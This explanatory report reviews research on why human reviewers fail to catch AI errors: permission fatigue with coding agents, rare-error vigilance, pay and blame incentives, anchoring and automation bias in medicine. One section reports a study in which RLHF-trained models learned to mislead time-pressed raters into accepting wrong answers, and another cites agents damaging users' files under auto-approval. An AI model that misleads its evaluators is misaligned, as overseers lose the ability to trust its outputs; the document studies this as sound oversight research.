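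Tired users can also turn off the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions had been approved automatically, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so rest would not have helped. Since the study looked only at reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

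Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules for what an agent could do, what it could not do, and what it had to ask about. Users received fewer requests to approve actions that went too far than under the other designs, but they approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead under the users' own rules, users had approved 133 when asked. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already done the checking, though the experiment did not establish why they approved more.

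Approving an action without review can be a deliberate choice. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people adjusted their scrutiny to their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and the time available. Some clicked through familiar requests, and some skipped review when they were busy. The researchers warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

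Experienced users may also be changing how they supervise. Anthropic's usage data in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* show that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But according to another summary of the same study, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may supervise better than someone who approves every step without reading. The figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

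### Rare errors among many correct outputs

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals by having people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell noticeably after the first half hour. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

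Mackworth's result is about attention fading over time, but Wolfe and colleagues' result also depends on expectations. People who rarely find anything give up the search sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a find. This can be quite rational. Take a reviewer with a sensitivity d′ of about 1.7, as in the earlier example, who wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a missed error exactly as bad as a false alarm. If e is the AI's error rate, the best criterion is

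c = ln[(1 − e) / e] / d′

When half the outputs are wrong, c is 0 and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. When 5% are wrong, c rises to about 1.75 and the catch rate falls to 18%. When 1% are wrong, the reviewer catches only 3%. The catch rate falls even though this imaginary reviewer is neither tired nor rushed. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones so heavily that most suspicious signs are false alarms, and ignoring them minimises total mistakes.

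The catch rate recovers if missed errors matter more than false alarms. With a 5% error rate, a reviewer who considers a missed error 19 times as bad as a false alarm should set c back to 0, which catches 80% of the errors but wrongly rejects 20% of the correct outputs. That weighting might make sense for wrongly refused benefits, where a false alarm takes some staff time and a missed error leaves someone without money. But the reviewer needs to know about this trade-off and have time to follow up all the false alarms.

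Expectations may also change quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some tasks had a defect that nobody could overlook because it made the automatic checks fail. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative. But if suspicion does fade after a single success, an occasional reminder that the AI makes mistakes won't keep reviewers alert for long.

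### Other duties at the same time

A reviewer with other work may not look at the output when it matters. In a classic study, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system checked for faults. Participants became much worse at noticing the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant than when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed its failures very well whether its reliability changed or not.

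This suggests that competing work can matter more than the difficulty of the check. Rosbach and colleagues note that most research links automation bias to multitasking, although it also occurs when people have only one task. Permission requests also compete with other work, because they interrupt developers busy with the project the agent is meant to help with.

Frequent false alarms are also harder to cope with when reviewers have other duties. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a security company, in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. On those figures, about 760 alerts a day would be genuine, and a team that chose which ones to examine at random would miss about 500 of them. In practice, analysts learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless and ignore those. This saves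 time, but they will probably miss an attack that looks like a familiar harmless alert.

An analyst who ignores alerts distrusts the system, and an official who signs every draft may trust it too much, but both have stopped checking individual outputs. Asking a busy analyst to be more sceptical of the software would make the problem worse, because the analyst already assumes that most alerts are wrong. Fewer false alarms, or hours set aside only for review, would help more.

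### Hurried raters and the training of AI models

Hurried review can also affect what AI systems learn, through the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. If hurried raters reward answers that only look right, the model may learn to give more of them.

For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people roughly three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programming problems.

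The study gives reason to worry about deadlines, but it did not measure their effect, because it compared answers from before and after training and every rater had limited time. With an hour for each answer, raters might have noticed the more persuasive errors, or they might have found them just as convincing. The models are also several generations old. Even so, the result gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' concern.

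### From minutes to months

The timed experiments most consistently found that people think less for themselves when they are short of time and can already see the AI's answer. It is less certain that they also accept more wrong answers. Online workers did in two experiments. The pathologists' reversals were no more frequent, but that study was too small to rule out a moderate increase. The evidence that more time helps is weaker still. Extra time helped in Rastogi and colleagues' small experiment, but in their larger one it made little difference unless people also had a reason to doubt the AI.

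None of these experiments resembles a job, since the longest gave developers four hours and most lasted well under one. A countdown on every case also differs from a daily quota, which lets a reviewer work quickly through easy files and take longer on hard ones. Rosbach and colleagues make this point about pathologists, whose deadlines come from the number of specimens. A skilled reviewer might therefore cope better with a quota than the countdown experiments suggest, unless nearly all the files are hard.

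In other respects, the experiments probably overstate how well people review AI outputs at work, because their participants saw errors so often. Swaroop and colleagues' AI gave poor advice 40% of the time, and the predictions in Rastogi and colleagues' first test were wrong about as often. A reviewer whose AI is wrong once in a hundred outputs has much less reason to stay alert, and has months to get bored and form habits. But real reviewers also have some advantages, since they know the work, may learn where the AI tends to fail, and may care more about a real claimant than about an imaginary alien.

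These differences don't all point in the same direction, so nobody can turn the laboratory figures into a safe number of minutes per case. The figures do justify treating adequate time as necessary. A reviewer with 72 seconds can't read a file that takes six minutes to read. But an employer who allows the full six minutes still has to find out whether reviewers use them to look for errors, and whether they still do so after several months.

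## Whether pay, targets and blame change how carefully people check

A reviewer with six minutes for a file still has to decide whether to spend them looking for errors. The work is tiring, most outputs are correct, and often nobody will notice the wrong ones. People who blame working conditions for poor review expect reviewers to check more carefully if employers reward them for finding errors and stop punishing them for objecting. The argument is strong, but experiments have supported only parts of it.

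### When a check is worth the reviewer's effort

Suppose that a reviewer thinks only about personal gains and losses. Let e be the AI's error rate, H the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, R the reviewer's reward for finding it, and C what the check costs the reviewer. Checking pays only if

e × H × R > C

If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a check finds 80% of errors and the reviewer earns £20 for each error found, then each check earns the reviewer £0.32 on average (0.02 × 0.8 × £20). A five-minute check costs £1.25 of the reviewer's time at £15 an hour, so the reward would have to be about £78 per error for the reviewer to break even.

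The reward can be praise, avoided blame or the satisfaction of sparing a claimant a wrongful refusal, as well as money. Salaried reviewers don't lose £1.25 by checking, because they earn the same for those five minutes however they spend them. But checking still takes effort and leaves them less time for whatever else they need to get done.

A better AI weakens the motive to check, because errors become rarer while each check takes as long as before.

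| AI's error rate | Expected gain from a check with a £20 reward | Reward needed for checking to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.60 | £16 |
| 5% | £0.80 | £31 |
| 2% | £0.32 | £78 |
| 1% | £0.16 | £156 |
| 0.5% | £0.08 | £313 |

It makes sense to check an accurate AI less, but reviewers have a reason to stop too early. If a missed error costs a claimant £500 and a check catches 80% of errors, checking at a 2% error rate prevents £8 of harm on average and costs £1.25. Checking remains worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.3%. But a reviewer who is paid £20 for each error caught has no personal reason to check once the rate falls below about 8%.

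Checking can also get the reviewer into trouble. Let F be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides after a check, and B the personal penalty for each. Checking then pays only if

e × H × R > C + (1 − e) × F × B

With F at 5% and B at £20, the expected penalty is £0.98, about three times the expected reward of £0.32. The reward would now have to be about £139 to make checking worthwhile, and with a £20 reward even an instant check would leave the reviewer worse off. The reviewer could reduce the risk of a penalty by checking but not reporting weaker doubts, but then some errors would get through anyway.

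An employer could make up the difference, but has a financial reason to do so only if it loses money when errors are missed. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that clients can't tell from AI-assisted work whether the staff of the firm selling it could have caught a failure, so the firm can prove its staff's ability only by promising to pay if the work fails. Bauer's model is about contracts between firms and doesn't cover what motivates individual reviewers.

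### A small bonus

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied both the reward for accuracy and how much effort it took to reject a figure. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to verify greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables and either accepted the figure for each or marked it as wrong. The first three figures were all correct for some people and all wrong for others, to test whether early impressions of the AI last. The results come from the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

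Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures meaningfully affected how accurate participants were, how often they missed errors or how often they rejected correct figures.

This is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because the bonus was so small. Someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5p from it, less than a penny per table. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each table, so the basic fee came to roughly 20p a minute. An extra minute on one table therefore cost them more than the whole expected bonus. On the simple model, they had almost no reason to check harder. In the 2025 preprint, Beck and colleagues accept that the bonus may have been too low or seemed out of reach.

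They also suggest that people were already doing their best, and the pattern of mistakes gives this some support. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. A larger bonus might have persuaded some people to reread the definitions, but it could not have made a difficult table easy to understand.

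### The effort of objecting

Half the participants also had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They objected less often than the others, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to mark the error, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for the participants' characteristics. The extra step seems to have raised people's threshold for objecting without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. In a benefits office, rejecting fewer correct figures would still not make up for missing more errors, because a missed error can leave someone without money.

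At work, objecting usually takes far more effort than typing a number. A Nevada referee who rejects the AI's ruling presumably has to write another, whereas accepting it takes only a signature. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether outputs are correct and another fix the ones the first group flags. Reviewers could then flag an error without making more work for themselves. This arrangement suits short tasks like theirs better than benefit appeals, where the second person would have to read the whole file again.

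Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half of them caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

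The experiment does not establish that sceptics make the best reviewers. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes but could not assign them, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful. Suspicion was also unusually useful here because more than half the figures were wrong. If only 2% had been wrong, the same suspicion would have led mainly to false alarms. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of reviewers, which seems safer than choosing only sceptics.

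### Better AI, less effort

A better AI makes fewer mistakes, but it also gives people less reason to check its advice. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that final decisions can get worse as a result. In the paper's model, a recruiter can follow the AI's advice about a candidate or make an effort to learn the truth. Suppose that effort offsets a tenth of the value of a correct decision. If the AI leaves the recruiter 88% sure, checking is worthwhile and the decision will be right. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 92% sure, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the recruiter follows the advice and is wrong 8% of the time.

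The size of this loss depends on the assumption that a check always reveals the truth. If recruiters who checked were right only 85% of the time, they would do better to follow an AI that was right 92% of the time. Dell'Acqua made the assumption for simplicity and argues that better AI could still worsen decisions if checks were imperfect.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates and asked each to judge 44 job applications. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's ability from an international survey of adult skills. One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew how accurate their recommendations were. Everyone could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy. The first 12 applications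 were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The table gives approximate results after Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Accuracy of the AI | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| More than 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

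Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they also made better decisions is weak, since their lead of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. Their lead was larger on a finer measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was only borderline. They also did not clearly open more sections of each application. The benefit of the weaker AI came mostly from recruiters who described themselves as experienced.

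The recruiters with the 85% AI also did not simply accept its advice, as the image of someone asleep at the wheel suggests. They rejected 26% of the recommendations although only about 15% were wrong, so at least 11% of their decisions were needless overrides. If they had accepted every recommendation without reading the applications, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. The 85% AI alone beat both groups, so it would be a mistake for an employer to buy worse software because of this result. The result also supports the view that people should review fewer AI decisions.

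Popular accounts have overstated the result. The group with the 85% AI did slightly better than the group with none, but Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

The experiment also doesn't show how a bonus affects people's attention, because every group had the same one. The $20 bonus works out to at most 63 cents for each of the 32 applications that counted. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive, but did not test this.

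### Having to explain a decision

People may also check more carefully if they think they will have to explain their performance to someone, an expectation psychologists call accountability. Most of the evidence comes from simulated flights. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft, watched its gauges and reported its position. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes but that their instruments were always right.

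The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, while students without it, who had to watch the instruments, missed 0.2. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 89 compared with 84 for students without it.

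In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who had to identify friends and enemies in a simulated battle. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but not when the researchers held them accountable.

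Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held airline pilots accountable in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. Only in a later analysis did they notice that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

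One explanation for the difference is that pilots already feel responsible for a flight, while students have little at stake until an experimenter gives them a stake. Office reviewers could resemble either group. A benefits officer may care a great deal about claimants, but doesn't share the consequences of a missed error as a pilot does. Wilkins notes in a thesis that most research on accountability has studied how people deal with each other, not how they work with automation. The case for accountability in AI review therefore still depends heavily on simulator studies of students.

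### Whose interests the reviewer serves

Reviewers who check carefully may still be looking for the wrong thing. The hiring and lending experiments that the EDPS describes come from *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums the person they hired had solved, or how much their borrower had repaid.

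About two-thirds of the professionals also saw an AI's grades for each person. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither characteristic. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals made little use of either. Even when the AI strongly favored one candidate, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's conference paper, reports that most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The researchers concluded that the professionals were too reluctant to use the AI rather than too trusting of it. As in Dell'Acqua's experiment, people rejected advice even though following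 it would have earned them more money.

The AI's grades did affect who got chosen. Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI moved choices towards men and Germans. The professionals' own preferences continued to influence their choices whichever AI they had. How much they said they relied on the AI wasn't clearly related to how often they followed it, so an employer can't learn much by asking reviewers whether they defer to it.

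EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness", but there is much less evidence for this. The claim comes from follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers and workshops with some of them, not from the choices of all 1,411 participants. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. This is believable, but 13 volunteers can't show how common the attitude is.

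The main experiment can't settle the question either, because participants earned money for choosing productive workers and reliable borrowers but nothing for choosing fairly. Those who ignored fairness were responding to that incentive. A useful follow-up would test whether paying some participants for fair choices as well leads them to overrule the generic AI more often.

Many employers create the same imbalance. If a bank measures its loan officers on repayments but merely tells them to watch for discrimination, an officer gains nothing by correcting a discriminatory recommendation. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. Without that information, an employer can't reward good overrides.

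### Volume targets

Reviewers who are paid by volume lose money when they spend longer checking a file. Suppose an employer stops paying £15 an hour and pays 30p per file instead. A reviewer who completes 300 files in six hours still earns £90, but a five-minute check now costs them £1.25 in lost pay, because they could have completed about four files in that time.

A minimum quota affects reviews less evenly. A reviewer who is behind late in the afternoon has no time for even one full check, while one who has already met the quota can take as long as they like. How carefully someone reads a claimant's file could then depend on when it reached the front of the queue. Managers can also set targets for the outcome, as UnitedHealth's did, and then disagreeing with the AI counts against employees even if they have plenty of time.

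Neither Beck and colleagues nor Dell'Acqua set a volume target, so their experiments can't show how much such a target reduces checking. Research on accountability provides indirect evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people did better when they had to answer for their overall performance or for accurate decisions. There is no reason to expect the same benefit when a manager asks only how many files a reviewer has finished, because that makes the reviewer answerable for speed.

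Replacing the volume target with a minimum number of overrides would not help, because reviewers could meet the minimum by rejecting correct outputs. As the AI became more accurate, they would have to reject more correct outputs to meet it.

### One-sided blame

Blame depends on which mistakes are discovered. When a system logs overrides, it records each one under the reviewer's name, but an accepted error looks like any other accepted output and may never be noticed. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences, particularly if the system later proves to have been right. Polish job-centre clerks had a similar fear.

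Suppose a reviewer doubts an output and thinks there is a probability q that the AI is wrong. Let a be the chance that an accepted error comes to light, and o the chance that a wrongful override does. If the penalty is the same for both, a reviewer who wants only to avoid blame will override when

q × a > (1 − q) × o

If half of wrongful overrides come to light but only a tenth of accepted errors do, a reviewer who wants to avoid being caught in a mistake will override the AI only when more than 83% sure that it is wrong. A reviewer who is 75% sure that a claimant deserves the benefit would still accept the AI's recommendation to refuse it. This happens even when no manager forbids overrides, as long as someone examines the overrides and nobody examines the acceptances.

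Blame can also make reviewers override the AI too often. After a scandal, an agency might trace every harmful output back to the person who approved it. If half of accepted errors are now discovered but only a tenth of wrongful overrides are, the threshold for overriding falls to a 17% chance that the AI is wrong. The reviewer would then reject an output that was 80% likely to be right. The agency would see fewer accepted errors and might think that review had improved, while more claimants received wrong decisions because reviewers had overruled a correct AI.

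Fear of blame may lead some American judges to detain defendants whom a risk assessment would release, since a mistaken release can come to light, unlike a mistaken detention. Judges also have other reasons for detaining people, so researchers can't tell from their decisions alone how much fear of blame contributes.

Accountability might also lead to needless overrides in another way. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite research in which people penalised algorithms more than human advisers for errors. They expect people who must answer for a decision to examine advice more critically and so to give more weight to an algorithm's imperfections. If they are right, stricter accountability would reduce deference to a poor AI, but people could also trust an accurate AI less than it deserves and lose some of its benefit.

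To address this, an employer could examine a random sample of acceptances as closely as it examines overrides, and treat honest mistakes of either kind the same way. A reviewer with a doubt would then have less reason to choose the answer that is easier to defend. The employer would still need to log overrides. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals sometimes overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of candidate they preferred, and nobody could detect such a pattern without a log.

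## Whether reviewers can still weigh the evidence once they have seen the AI's answer

A reviewer may have plenty of time for each file, no quota, and a manager who treats honest mistakes of either kind the same way, but still see the AI's answer before opening the file. If seeing the answer first is enough to steer the reviewer's judgement, better working conditions can solve only part of the problem, and employers would also have to change what reviewers see and when. Most experiments with doctors suggest that the answer does steer their judgement, sometimes strongly. Some reviewers still notice when the AI is wrong, but they tend to have advantages that the others lacked.

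### How a first answer shapes the check

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards a figure they saw first. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The number had no bearing on the question, but the median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

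An AI's answer usually contains information, so a reviewer who moves towards it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a reviewer would have estimated a claimant's overpayment at £200, and the AI's estimate is £400. If the two estimates are equally reliable and independent, the reviewer should settle on £300. Anchoring means moving further than the AI's reliability justifies, for example to £380. To measure anchoring, a researcher needs to know how reliable the AI is and what the reviewer would have estimated without seeing its answer.

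The AI's answer also affects which evidence people look for. Someone checking whether the AI was right to refuse a claim will tend to look for reasons to refuse, and may stop after finding one. This is called confirmation bias. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) show how this bias can hide an AI's mistake even from people who see the result of every decision. They asked physicians to decide whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

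The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Right answer |
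|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients who got it | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients who got it | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The way the physicians gathered their evidence partly explains this. To find out whether a drug works, they had to compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. In the first experiment, they gave it to an average of about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three for comparison, and to about 17 of the other 30. At a 70% recovery rate, they would have seen about 19 treated patients recover in the first group and 12 in the second. A physician who remembered the number of recoveries rather than the rate would conclude that the labels were right.

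Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it was reasonable for the physicians to follow the AI's labels at first, because they knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI had chosen the labels. Their final ratings are harder to justify, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on how they used the drug.

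These physicians had only a label to work from, which leaves out most of the case. Suppose that software labels 100 benefit claims "probably ineligible" and is wrong about 20 of them because it missed a payslip. A reviewer who sees only the label can't tell those 20 claims from the other 80. If the reviewer rejects a quarter of the labels, they will on average reject a quarter of the wrong ones and a quarter of the right ones. The catch rate then equals the false alarm rate, and sensitivity, d′, is zero however careful the reviewer is. A written summary is better than a label because the reviewer may spot a contradiction in it, but it won't reveal a payslip that the software overlooked.

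### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical imaging is a fairer test, because the doctor has the whole image and researchers can usually establish the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as the output of an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

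| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got only five or six of the 12 right on average. However, these figures compare mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, not the same mammograms with and without AI, so some of the gap must come from the help that correct suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a system they use at work.

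In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) compared how well the same 40 clinicians found torn ligaments in scans of 200 knees with and without AI. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made with it and affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

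The 45.5% is less alarming than it sounds. In 200 scans, the average clinician would make about 26 mistakes alone and about seven with the AI. Automation bias would account for about three of those seven. A hospital that withdrew the AI would prevent those three mistakes but bring back many more. The study gives good reason to try to reduce automation bias, but it doesn't show that the clinicians were better off without the AI.

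An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to mark something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme assess the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking also showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as some evidence that the breast was healthy.

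When the AI had marked a harmless area, readers correctly cleared 39% of these healthy cases, up from 21% when they read alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI and only two did with it, although the AI had marked three areas. Anchoring on the marks should have produced more false alarms. Each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100, and the highest on that case was 35, which readers may have found reassuring.

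The results are tentative, because there were only ten readers and they all used the AI in the second round. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening. Another eye-tracking study, described in RSNA (2025), found that AI improved cancer detection and helped radiologists concentrate on suspicious areas. The two findings are compatible, because drawing attention to marked areas helps when the cancer is in one of them and does harm when it is somewhere else.

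### Judging first

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the AI's. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, which means any design that makes people think for themselves before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on about 200 online participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked.

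Overall, people followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking. An employer who introduced such a design could therefore expect complaints, and might see little improvement among the reviewers who most needed it.

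A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 was less encouraging. Schlicker and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with no time limit and unlimited replays. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half listened first, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

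The researchers told both groups that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but they had rigged its recommendations to get worse. It was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians caught 58% of the AI's errors and accepted the rest. Among those who listened first, accuracy before they saw the recommendation stayed about the same throughout, and from the second block onwards it was higher than the accuracy physicians achieved with the AI.

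After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

There was no sign that judging first helped physicians catch errors. In the last block, those who had judged first caught 52% of the errors, while those who had seen the recommendation from the start caught 65%. With 24 people in each group, that gap alone could be due to chance.

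The physicians made good initial judgements but abandoned many of them when they revised their answers. Their confidence in their initial judgements also fell as the AI got worse, even though those judgements were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Given that figure, deferring to the AI was sensible at first. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and the AI 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 22% of cases, and the AI will be right in 86% of those, so a physician who always switches to the AI's answer will be right more often. But if the AI is always wrong, they will disagree in 80% of cases. A physician who kept count of the disagreements would become suspicious, though few people would think to do that while concentrating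 on heart sounds.

If reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's answer, their employer can count how often that judgement differs from the AI's, which it can't do if the AI's answer comes first. A sudden rise in disagreements would be a sign that something had changed, even if reviewers still accepted every output. The employer could also pass disagreements to a second reviewer instead of asking the first to settle them. The trial tested neither idea, but both use reviewers' first judgements, which were better there than their final ones.

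Asking reviewers for their own view before they see the AI's answer is a popular recommendation, which Mitchell and colleagues make for AI agents. The trial suggests that the Nevada referees might need more than that, because a referee who writes down a view and then sees a polished ruling that disagrees with it may give way. The DWP avoids this problem by withholding the risk rating, so the employee never has an AI answer to switch to.

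This was a single small trial. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, and none could examine the patient or look at other test results. The AI's accuracy also fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, which seldom happens with real systems. The result doesn't invalidate the earlier success with online participants, but an employer should no longer assume, without testing its own reviewers, that having them judge a case before seeing the AI's answer will work.

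### Explanations, warnings and withheld answers

The evidence for other remedies is mixed or nonexistent. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) surveyed earlier reviews and found that they generally recommended remedies without bringing together evidence on how well those remedies work.

The most popular suggestion is to show reviewers the AI's reasons, on the theory that they can then spot a bad one. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with people who either answered questions from a law school admission test or judged whether reviews were positive. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. People may assume the AI is competent because it gives reasons, without checking whether the reasons are good.

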